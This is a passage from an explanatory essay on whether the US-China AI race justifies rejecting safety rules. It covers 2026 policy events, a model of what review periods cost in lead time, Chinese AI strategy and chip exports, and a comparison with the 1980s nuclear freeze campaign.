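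Sacks suspected the leading companies of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would hobble newer rivals. He wrote that companies frightened of their own models could slow down by themselves and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". OpenAI's pause in July shows that a company can do this. But the advice is hard to reconcile with his view of China. Sacks opposes national restraint because a rival would carry on, and a company that slows down alone also has rivals that would carry on. If every American frontier developer took his advice, the country's lead would shrink just as it would under a law.

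Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win the race either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt both efforts, because it would slow the leaders and because it assumes that a developer can withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once thousands of people have copies.

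Leavy is right that a recall requirement would be hard on open-weight developers. But he also says China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of the Qwen models in six months. China gained that lead while American developers faced few restrictions, so a lack of rules evidently doesn't guarantee success. Amodei had written that summer that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison records.

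### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry responded in general terms. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

The commerce ministry, which handles trade disputes, was more direct, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy. Trump had just rejected the plan.

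The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, published the fullest criticism, though its articles are not statements of government policy. It quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang said that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while using restrictions on chips, computing power and models to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". The AI Now Institute had made a similar argument about American lobbying.

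Xiang's complaint shows why it was so easy to call the plan containment. Suppose the American lead is seven months, tighter chip controls widen it to twelve, and both countries then agree to slow down at the same rate. The United States could slow down without losing its lead, while China would be agreeing to stay a year behind at the request of the country that had just pushed it further back. Amodei can reply that the United States couldn't risk slowing down at all without the controls. That may be true, but it gives Beijing no reason to accept the agreement.

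Beijing would have wanted the chips even if no one had proposed a slowdown, so it also had an interest in calling the plan containment. Its reply therefore doesn't show how it would respond to an offer of mutual restraint without new chip controls. Whether one rule could combine containment with cooperation is a separate question.

### Talks without a slowdown

The two governments were discussing AI within days. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that officials had discussed it during trade consultations. Later that week, after Xi Jinping visited Trump in Washington, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

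The governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They set no starting date and didn't say which incidents would count or what they would tell each other, as the Greek publication InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

The planned US-China AI incident channel may give Washington a reason to regulate, because a domestic reporting rule would help the United States deal with China. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own major companies to report serious incidents. California and New York have passed such requirements, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal one.

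On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and those terms concern how companies supervise themselves, not how fast they develop AI. That may be why Nvidia could sign. In November Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by then, but it had promised to do so before the Accord existed.

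On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

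Six days later, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In September, Amodei had asked for action against this kind of remote access. Nothing shows that his essay prompted the rule, but the US government had now adopted part of his containment programme without setting a binding limit on the pace of development.

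The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military action autonomously, as Rediff reported in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That agreement would limit how armies use AI but not how fast anyone develops it. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

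Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

### Whose argument is it now?

These events suggest that the state has taken over the race argument and can keep using it without the industry's support. Trump used it against the heads of the companies that had once made it. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described a "fearful industry on one side and the fearless governments on the other".

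The White House also applies the argument selectively. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it used export-control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The administration that warned most loudly against unilateral restraints on American developers imposed one on a leading developer.

But the argument kept some support in the industry. Huang and Sacks, a technology investor, sided with Trump. Even Amodei still accepted part of it, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

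Alternatively, the companies' appeal may have been too self-interested to be a fair test. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay. A company in the lead has something to gain if everyone slows down. Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race for market share is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should be trusted to police itself. If OpenAI really was behind, self-interest explains Altman's support less well, though the company could still benefit from rules that held back smaller rivals.

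Suspicion of the companies' motives gave Trump and Sacks an easy way to refuse, but it doesn't explain why they chose to talk about China. The episode counts against the idea that politicians use the race argument only because AI companies tell them to. It doesn't show whether the argument would still prevail if all the AI companies asked to slow down, or whether Beijing would refuse a slowdown that left out chip controls.

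A better test would be whether the companies support a specific bill that would disadvantage them. Amodei moved towards this in November, when he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In the same essay he urged the United States not to weaken its export controls.

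## Is the argument correct?

The race argument is weak against rules that require disclosure, audits or testing before release, because developers can comply with them while they train their next models. It is stronger against limits on training, but how much stronger depends on whether a lead of a few months could become permanent and whether China is trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

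### Why an authoritarian lead could be dangerous

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both worry about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Progress would no longer depend on how fast human researchers can work, so it would speed up sharply. The leading country could then use its AI to develop weapons its rivals couldn't match, such as huge drone swarms, or missile defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. Aschenbrenner wrote that in such a period "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and Amodei wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this line of thought the "dominance doctrine".

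A short lead could matter this much even if China never fell further behind in calendar time. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, seven months later. At an ordinary pace, its models are slightly out of date. If automated research packs five years of progress into seven months, the same lag puts China behind by what used to be five years of progress.

The same would be true for the United States if China were ahead, and an authoritarian government might use such power to make its rule permanent. Amadori and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI surveillance "might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime". Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but call Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable.

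AI already gives armies an advantage. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reports that a 20-person American targeting team using the Pentagon's Maven system matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person team of the 2003 Iraq war. But that advantage came from using existing models. An army whose models are seven months older could make much the same gain, so how quickly an army adopts AI matters more today than whether it has the latest model.

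### What rules cost developers

Abiri argues that well-designed rules need not slow developers and can even speed them up. Some of his most relevant evidence comes from China, which has required security assessments of generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023. Baidu waited about six months for approval, but regulators had approved 11 companies by early September 2023. Once the paperwork was standard, they approved most leading Chinese models within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

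China's experience suggests that testing before release can take half a year while a regulator is still developing the process, and a few weeks once the process is established. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while this testing was required, though they might have narrowed it faster without it. China's reviews also cover political content, and a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might take more or less time.

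Most of Abiri's other evidence comes from outside AI, and some of it doesn't support his case:

- Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", a scheme in which companies try out new products under supervision. It cut the time companies needed to get authorisation by 40 percent. But the comparison is with the regulator's usual process, so it shows that a good approval process is faster than a slow one, not that approval is faster than no approval.
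- The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri presents this as a success, and for medicines it probably was. But if AI developers had to stop training for 9.9 months, they would lose more than the six to nine months by which David Sacks thought the United States led.
- Abiri introduces a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation. In it, 57 percent named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, but they were talking about the market for digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.
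- IBM reported that common standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it took to clear outside data for use by 58 percent. This at least concerns AI, but it is one company's account of its own programme.

Abiri also cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, as an example of costly regulation. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. The burden on small banks is a good reason to exempt small companies, as California's SB 53 does by putting its main duties on the largest frontier developers.

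None of these figures is an estimate of what a frontier developer would spend on a safety report or an audit. The companies' behaviour is a better guide. The largest developers published safety plans before any state required them, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. Companies competing this closely would be unlikely to volunteer for something that delayed them by months. A legal duty could be more of a burden than a promise, because a company can quietly drop a promise that becomes inconvenient. But Abiri's more modest claim, that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one, holds up well.

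### A 30-day review

Suppose the United States leads China by four months, or about 120 days, and requires a 30-day government review of each new frontier model, while China doesn't slow down at all. Four months is less than both Sacks's estimate and the seven-month average that ChinaTalk took from Epoch, so the example favours opponents of the review.

The effect on the lead depends on what the developer is allowed to do during those 30 days. If it has to stop all work on its next model, it loses 30 days, a quarter of the lead. If only the release has to wait, the next model is ready on time and the developer loses almost none of its technical lead.

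A rule could also let training continue but stop the developer from using the new model in its own research until a review is over. Suppose the review takes 30 days and the new model would make research 20 percent faster. During the review, the developer does 30 days' worth of work, when with the new model it could have done what used to take 36. It can make up the missing six days' worth in five days once the review is over, so it loses five days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the developer loses 15 days.

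| During the 30-day review | Lead lost | Share of a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| All work on the next model stops | 30 days | 25% |
| Work continues without the new model, which would double research speed | 15 days | 12.5% |
| Work continues without the new model, which would raise research speed by 20% | 5 days | About 4% |
| Work continues with the new model, and only its release waits | Almost none | Almost 0% |

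Four reviews use up the whole lead if all work stops during each one. If only releases wait, each model comes out 30 days late, but the delays don't add up because the developer still finishes every model on schedule.

A late release still costs a developer revenue, which may leave it less to spend on training. A review could also overrun. If every release waited six months, as Baidu's did, a Chinese company four months behind would release comparable models two months before its American rival. The American company would suffer a serious commercial loss, even though it would still have the better model in-house. But Chinese developers that train on the outputs of American models would have to wait for those models too.

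The voluntary review that Trump approved in June 2026 is closest to the last row of the table, since it doesn't stop companies from training or using their models. A pause is closest to the first row, except that it would last much longer than 30 days. As AI does more of the research, rules on what developers may do with their own unreleased models will slow progress more, and the race argument against those rules will become stronger.

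### How long a lead lasts

The United States has led China in AI for years without extending its lead very far. Abiri reports that it had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Yet on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

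He says followers catch up quickly because researchers change jobs and take what they know with them, many developers publish their models, and the technology becomes much cheaper. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million training a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, although developing it probably cost far more overall.

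Abiri's scores make the gap look smaller than it probably was. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were getting most of the questions right, which left little room for a gap. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, and they may not notice when one model is better than another at difficult research. If the two countries had been almost level in early 2025, the seven-month average and Sacks's 2026 estimate would mean that the United States had since pulled ahead again.

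China has more likely stayed several months behind. Späth calls this the "rubber-band dynamic", in which open models repeatedly catch up with the best closed ones within months. He adds that this may not continue, because the leading companies are trying harder to stop others from copying their models.

In a pitch to investors that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Chinese developers were still only months behind in 2026. That counts against the prediction, but the later cycles it refers to have barely begun. In September 2026 Amodei said that AI was already speeding up its own development.

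The record so far therefore supports Abiri's view that a lead gained through deregulation won't last. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most AI research, and Abiri is inconsistent about that future. He argues that a lead of a few months matters little, but his discussion of AGI's dangers refers to the "potentially irreversible advantage" of being the first to deploy it as a weapon. If that advantage is real, a few months could matter enormously. He concedes that giving up some safety might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits.

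### Is Beijing racing?

China's published plans focus mostly on using AI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and help with the effects of an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one project, which it probably would do if it were trying to build superintelligence itself.

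China also spends less on AI than the United States. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) put China's expected spending in 2025 at $98 billion, while four American companies alone planned to spend $320 billion. Xi Jinping was trying to cool investment at the time because officials feared a glut of AI products, and many new data centres in China stood partly idle.

China's AI companies have more ambitious plans than its government. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective. But they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI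 will need a body to learn about the physical world.

People who think China is racing, or soon will be, can reply that these plans reflect its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. They might bet more on it if they had more chips. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to join the race once it understood what AGI could do, and called it a potentially "formidable adversary". Späth thinks the two countries are already in a winner-takes-all contest for global dominance, and that having the best models is among the things that matter most in it. A Five-Year Plan also wouldn't mention a secret programme if the government had started one.

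The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is weaker than the evidence that it isn't. But nearly all the evidence that it isn't comes from public statements and visible spending, which are good evidence of Beijing's priorities in early 2026 but a poor basis for predicting what it would do if an American company announced superintelligence.

The race argument can hold even if China isn't pursuing superintelligence. An American rule could end the United States' lead if Chinese companies simply kept improving their chatbots and military software. China's goals matter more for how dangerous it would be to fall behind, because a lag in chatbots is much less dangerous than a lag in a technology that could decide a war.

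China's AI rules don't show that it would match American restraint. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, argues that China's "strategic[ally] lenient" regulation may give its companies a short-term advantage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed". Both can be right, because the rules strictly limit what a public chatbot may say but don't apply to models that companies haven't offered to the public. Beijing is willing to delay a product for its own reasons, but it has put no comparable limit on training.

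### Does winning make a country safer?

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose a race to superintelligence, that the race could start a war, and that whoever won could lose control of the AI.

If China is racing anyway, the risk of losing is a poor reason not to race, since a country that stays out will probably fall behind. Their case therefore depends heavily on the claim that China hasn't started racing and that American talk of a race could provoke it to. They write that "only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative of an ASI race" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This goes too far, because their own footnote lists an NBC News report from October 2025 headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

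They are more cautious in their claims about war. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. The two countries could already end up fighting over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But they admit that neither country is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over what looks like harmless research. The danger would increase if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

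The risk of losing control of AI is their strongest point, because it would threaten the winner of a race as much as the loser. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. A race would give developers less time to make such systems safe and more reason to cut corners.

Aschenbrenner proposed winning a healthy lead and then using part of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this requires a government that cares about safety, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States. Their reply gained some support in September 2026, when Amodei proposed using part of the lead for safety work and Trump refused. A different president might have agreed, but a plan to race first and slow down later depends on who is in office at the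 time.

Their argument supports limits on the race to superintelligence, which are also the rules most likely to reduce a lead. It gives little reason for or against requiring a safety report.

Abiri claims more broadly that deregulation makes a country less secure now, within a few years and in the long run. In the short term, he says, it removes the labelling, disclosure and liability rules that would help fight AI-generated propaganda. But he also argues that AI spreads so fast that nobody can contain it. If so, a foreign propagandist can use an unlabelled Chinese model whatever American law requires. He also overstates how poorly developers control their models. He writes that Meta's Llama 3 "leaked within days", but Meta released that model for anyone to download, and the news article he cites, from March 2023, is about the original LLaMA.

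Rules can still improve security when American companies are the first to build the most dangerous models. If a new model can find flaws in banks' software, a month of early access lets the banks fix some of them before attackers can use the model to find them too. Attackers may have a similar Chinese model seven months later, but by then the banks will have had time to prepare. Giving up a few days of the American lead for that month would be worthwhile unless those days decided who reached superintelligence first.

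### Selling chips to the rival

The Trump administration has cited the race with China as a reason to cut AI rules, but it has also approved sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. In 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with Biden's export controls. According to Phenomenal World, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge in AI.

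The administration defended the sales by arguing that they would keep China dependent on the United States. Jensen Huang persuaded Trump that it was better for China to rely on American-designed chips than to go without them. Sacks argued that refusing to sell would encourage China to build its own. Chinese companies that bought from Nvidia would also be paying an American chipmaker instead of a Chinese one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack".

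Selling American chips to China could plausibly keep it dependent on them, because developers write software to suit particular chips and switching is expensive. That dependence might also give Washington leverage, since it could threaten to stop the sales. But the threat gives Beijing a reason to develop its own chips no matter how many American ones it can buy, and Chinese developers could use the American chips to catch up in the meantime.

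Beijing seems to have seen the danger. After Lutnick's remark, officials told Chinese developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. American manufacturers also depend on China for rare earths and other critical minerals, and in October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on them.

In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. The chipmakers had delivered none of these chips by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The policy therefore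 seems to have given China little computing power so far, but only because the chips weren't delivered.

If the American lead is so fragile that a safety report could endanger it, the United States clearly should not sell China hundreds of thousands of the chips it lacks. Officials can avoid this contradiction by defining victory as market share, as Sacks did, but that weakens their case against safety rules.

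The inconsistency is a reason to doubt that these officials believe their own warnings, but it doesn't make the race argument false, because other people apply it consistently. Amodei wants tighter chip controls so that the United States can slow down without falling behind, and many members of Congress oppose both chip sales to China and strict rules at home.

Congress may soon settle part of the dispute. Huang resigned in November 2026, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance. The episode strengthened a push by both parties for tighter chip controls. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them remotely. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions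 to the annual defence bill.

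## What did the nuclear freeze achieve against the claim that it would help the Soviets?

President Ronald Reagan used a version of the race argument in the early 1980s, when millions of Americans wanted to stop the nuclear arms race. He said the Soviet Union was ahead and a freeze would keep it ahead. The campaigners replied that both countries should stop together. This answer won over most voters and eventually the House of Representatives. The two governments never negotiated a freeze, but the campaign probably made Reagan more willing to hold arms talks.

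### A halt for both countries

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, thought they would win far more support by asking both countries to stop. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* quotes her telling activists that December that "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

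In April 1980 Forsberg's institute and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The two countries would then negotiate reductions.

The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* explains the purpose of the freeze's three bans. The ban on testing would keep the United States and the Soviet Union from developing better weapons, especially missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before launch. The ban on production would stop them from stockpiling weapons to deploy if the agreement collapsed, and the ban on deployment would keep their forces from growing. Both countries could still repair old weapons and replace them with the same type, so neither would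 be disarming.

Forsberg's supporters also thought a complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit. If a treaty allowed some new missiles, inspectors would have to count them and argue about which ones qualified, whereas under a halt any new missile leaving a factory would be a sign of cheating.

The freeze would have bound the United States only if it also bound the Soviet Union, so Jerry Falwell, a television preacher close to Reagan, was wrong to call its supporters "unilateral disarmers". Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) credits much of the campaign's success to this simple idea of stopping together. But a mutual halt can still favour a side that is ahead or cheats, and the freeze's more careful critics concentrated on those two risks.

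### What the campaign won and lost

The campaign started with local votes and reached Congress within two years.

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | Freeze won in 59 of 62 |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Freeze won in 159 of 180 |
| August 5, 1982 | U.S. House | Freeze lost to a substitute, 204 to 202 |
| September and November 1982 | Voters in ten states | Freeze won in nine |
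| May 4, 1983 | U.S. House | Amended freeze passed, 278 to 149 |
| October 31, 1983 | U.S. Senate | Freeze set aside, 58 to 40 |

On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York, in what Wittner calls the largest political rally in American history up to then. He says the referendums that autumn, which were also held in Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties, covered about a third of the American electorate. The National Academies count fewer contests, 28 in November with 25 victories, but in both accounts the freeze won almost everywhere.

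A poll in April 1982 found 74 percent in favour of a bilateral, verifiable freeze and 18 percent against. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72 percent in favour and 20 percent against. These majorities don't show that Americans would have accepted a Soviet advantage. Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) points out that in two decades of surveys, the public had consistently opposed any agreement that left the United States inferior or relied on the Soviets to police themselves. Voters who held that view could still support the freeze, because the freeze they were asked about would bind both countries and let each check on the other.

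The churches made it harder to dismiss the campaign as a fringe cause. Wittner reports that all the major American religious bodies except the fundamentalist denominations supported the freeze. The Catholic bishops had said in 1976 that it was wrong even to threaten civilian populations as part of nuclear deterrence, and in 1983 they issued a pastoral letter on war and peace. The bishops as a group were not pacifists. Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York, who was responsible for Catholics in the armed forces, wrote in 1981 that deterrence was "morally tolerable" as long as the country sincerely sought a better way to keep the peace.

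In Congress, Reagan's allies offered a freeze of their own instead of opposing the idea outright. Their substitute, which won by two votes in August 1982, called for a freeze only after both countries had cut their forces to equal levels. This let members vote for something called a freeze without stopping any American weapons program.

Supporters of the original freeze claimed to have gained 20 to 30 House seats in that November's elections. The House passed their resolution the following May, but opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment would end the freeze if reductions didn't follow within a set time. The Republican Senate then blocked a freeze, as supporters had expected. They had mainly wanted to make every senator take a public position before the 1984 elections.

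Even if the Senate had agreed, the resolution would only have stated a goal for negotiations, without cutting off money for any weapon. The House that backed the freeze later funded the MX, a large new missile that a freeze would have stopped. According to the National Academies, some members voted for both the freeze and the missile.

In December 1983 the campaign asked Congress for a stronger measure. It would ban spending on warhead tests and on testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, provided the Soviets stopped too. Members could no longer support both the freeze and the MX missile, and the campaign lost some of its support in Congress. The earlier resolution had won a majority partly because it required so little.

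### The case against a freeze

Reagan said in March 1982 that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" in nuclear weapons. If he was right, a freeze would have preserved that advantage. It would have stopped the MX missile, new American bombers and the Trident II submarine missile, all of which were meant to correct weaknesses in American forces.

It wasn't clear that the Soviet Union was ahead. It had more and larger land-based missiles, while the United States had more strategic warheads, more bombers and better cruise missiles. The Heritage Foundation wrote that the Soviets had deployed at least nineteen new or upgraded types of strategic missile since 1971 and the United States only three. That comparison overstated the gap because the Soviet figure counted successive versions of the same missile separately.

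The critics had a better argument about which weapons would survive an attack. Accurate Soviet missiles threatened American missiles in fixed silos, and the freeze would have stopped the United States from building replacements that were harder to hit. The freeze also left out air defences and anti-submarine weapons, so the Soviets could have kept improving their defences against American bombers and submarines, while the United States couldn't have improved the weapons they carried in response. Supporters didn't expect those defences to improve enough to matter. But the House added air defences and threats to submarines to its 1983 resolution, so not every amendment was an attempt to wreck it.

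Western Europe also made the freeze harder to defend. The Soviet Union had about 600 intermediate-range missiles that could reach the United States' allies there, and the United States had no comparable missiles in Europe. In 1979 NATO had decided to deploy American missiles in Europe while also seeking talks. A freeze would have cancelled the deployment and left the Soviet missiles in place. Supporters replied that the overall balance between the superpowers protected Europe, but allies within range of the Soviet missiles had reason to want more protection than that.

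Reagan also thought a freeze would remove the Soviets' incentive to negotiate, because they would not give up weapons to end American programmes that had already stopped. The freeze's supporters believed instead that each new American weapon would lead the Soviets to build one of their own. Events in the late 1980s give Reagan's argument some support. Moscow agreed to remove its intermediate-range missiles, and by then the United States had missiles in Europe to trade for them.

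The last major objection was that the Soviets could cheat. The Reagan administration argued that the United States, as an open society, would keep its promise while nobody could be sure that the Soviets were keeping theirs. Some arms-control experts who had defended earlier treaties also doubted that inspectors could check small weapons, or aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Supporters had a strong reply about large weapons. Each country had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so one that secretly built another hundred would have increased its arsenal by at most half a percent.

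### Accusations of foreign influence

In October 1982 Reagan also said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. A month later he told reporters that there was "plenty of evidence" that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement, though he said most supporters were sincere.

One of his sources was a Reader's Digest article, Barron (1982), in *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, which itself described the movement as largely made up of patriotic, sensible people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* printed Forsberg's answers to the article's three specific claims about the campaign:

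- The article said that the campaign had held its founding meeting a month after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev mentioned a freeze. Forsberg had published her Call nearly a year before his speech.
- Two Soviet officials had attended that meeting. They had come to give a short public talk on how Moscow might respond, and they were unenthusiastic about a freeze.
- A prominent freeze supporter had gone to the first meeting of a pro-Soviet group. Forsberg said he stayed for two hours to make sure that his own organisation was not involved.

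Edward Boland, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said the FBI and CIA had found "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage, or manipulate" the movement. An FBI report released in March 1983 largely agreed, but also found that Moscow had tried to influence the movement. Soviet agents had sought contacts among American religious figures, and the report said a pro-Soviet group had played an important part in organising the New York rally. Reagan was therefore right that the Soviets saw an opportunity in the freeze but wrong that they had started it.

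Soviet support still caused the campaign trouble. In October 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations, and the General Assembly approved it by 84 votes to 19. A mutual freeze needs the rival's agreement, so the proposal should have helped the campaign, but the Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda. It also came weeks after the Soviets shot down a South Korean airliner, and Americans paid it little attention.

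In 2026 supporters of the AI build-out made similar accusations about China. After residents of Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a huge data centre, its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, called the organisers "proxies for the Chinese government". *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that he later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum claimed that some opposition to data centres was "foreign-sourced dark money". The Insider reported that O'Leary spoke of a fund worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but his team could point to only tens of thousands that might have come from abroad.

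As in 1982, there was some foreign activity. KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably run by a Chinese company for provincial governments, that had posed as Americans worried about electricity bills. OpenAI saw no sign that the accounts had succeeded. Walker's *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes about 200 accounts from another suspected Chinese bot farm. Roth's *Whose AI?* (2026) reports that Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, counted about 700 mentions of data centres by Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026.

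These efforts are tiny compared with the opposition they are supposed to explain. A Gallup poll that March found that 71 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area, whereas a Heatmap poll in August 2025 had found voters evenly split. The spread of data centres and rising electricity prices are a simpler explanation for such a fast change than these efforts. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main claims and found the evidence weak.

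Some politicians have taken the accusations further. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence. That is a reasonable way to find out whether the accusations are true, and a similar request from Boland produced the 1983 report. Semafor's *China has a growing role in US tech discourse* reports that another Republican called for legal action against nonprofits that he said China was backing. Lawsuits could frighten local groups that have nothing to do with China.

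Opponents of data centres also lack one of Forsberg's best defences, which was that her proposal would stop Soviet missiles as well as American ones. A county that blocks a data centre does nothing to stop construction in China, so critics can say the protesters are helping China even if they admit that China did not organise them.

### Did it change Reagan's policy?

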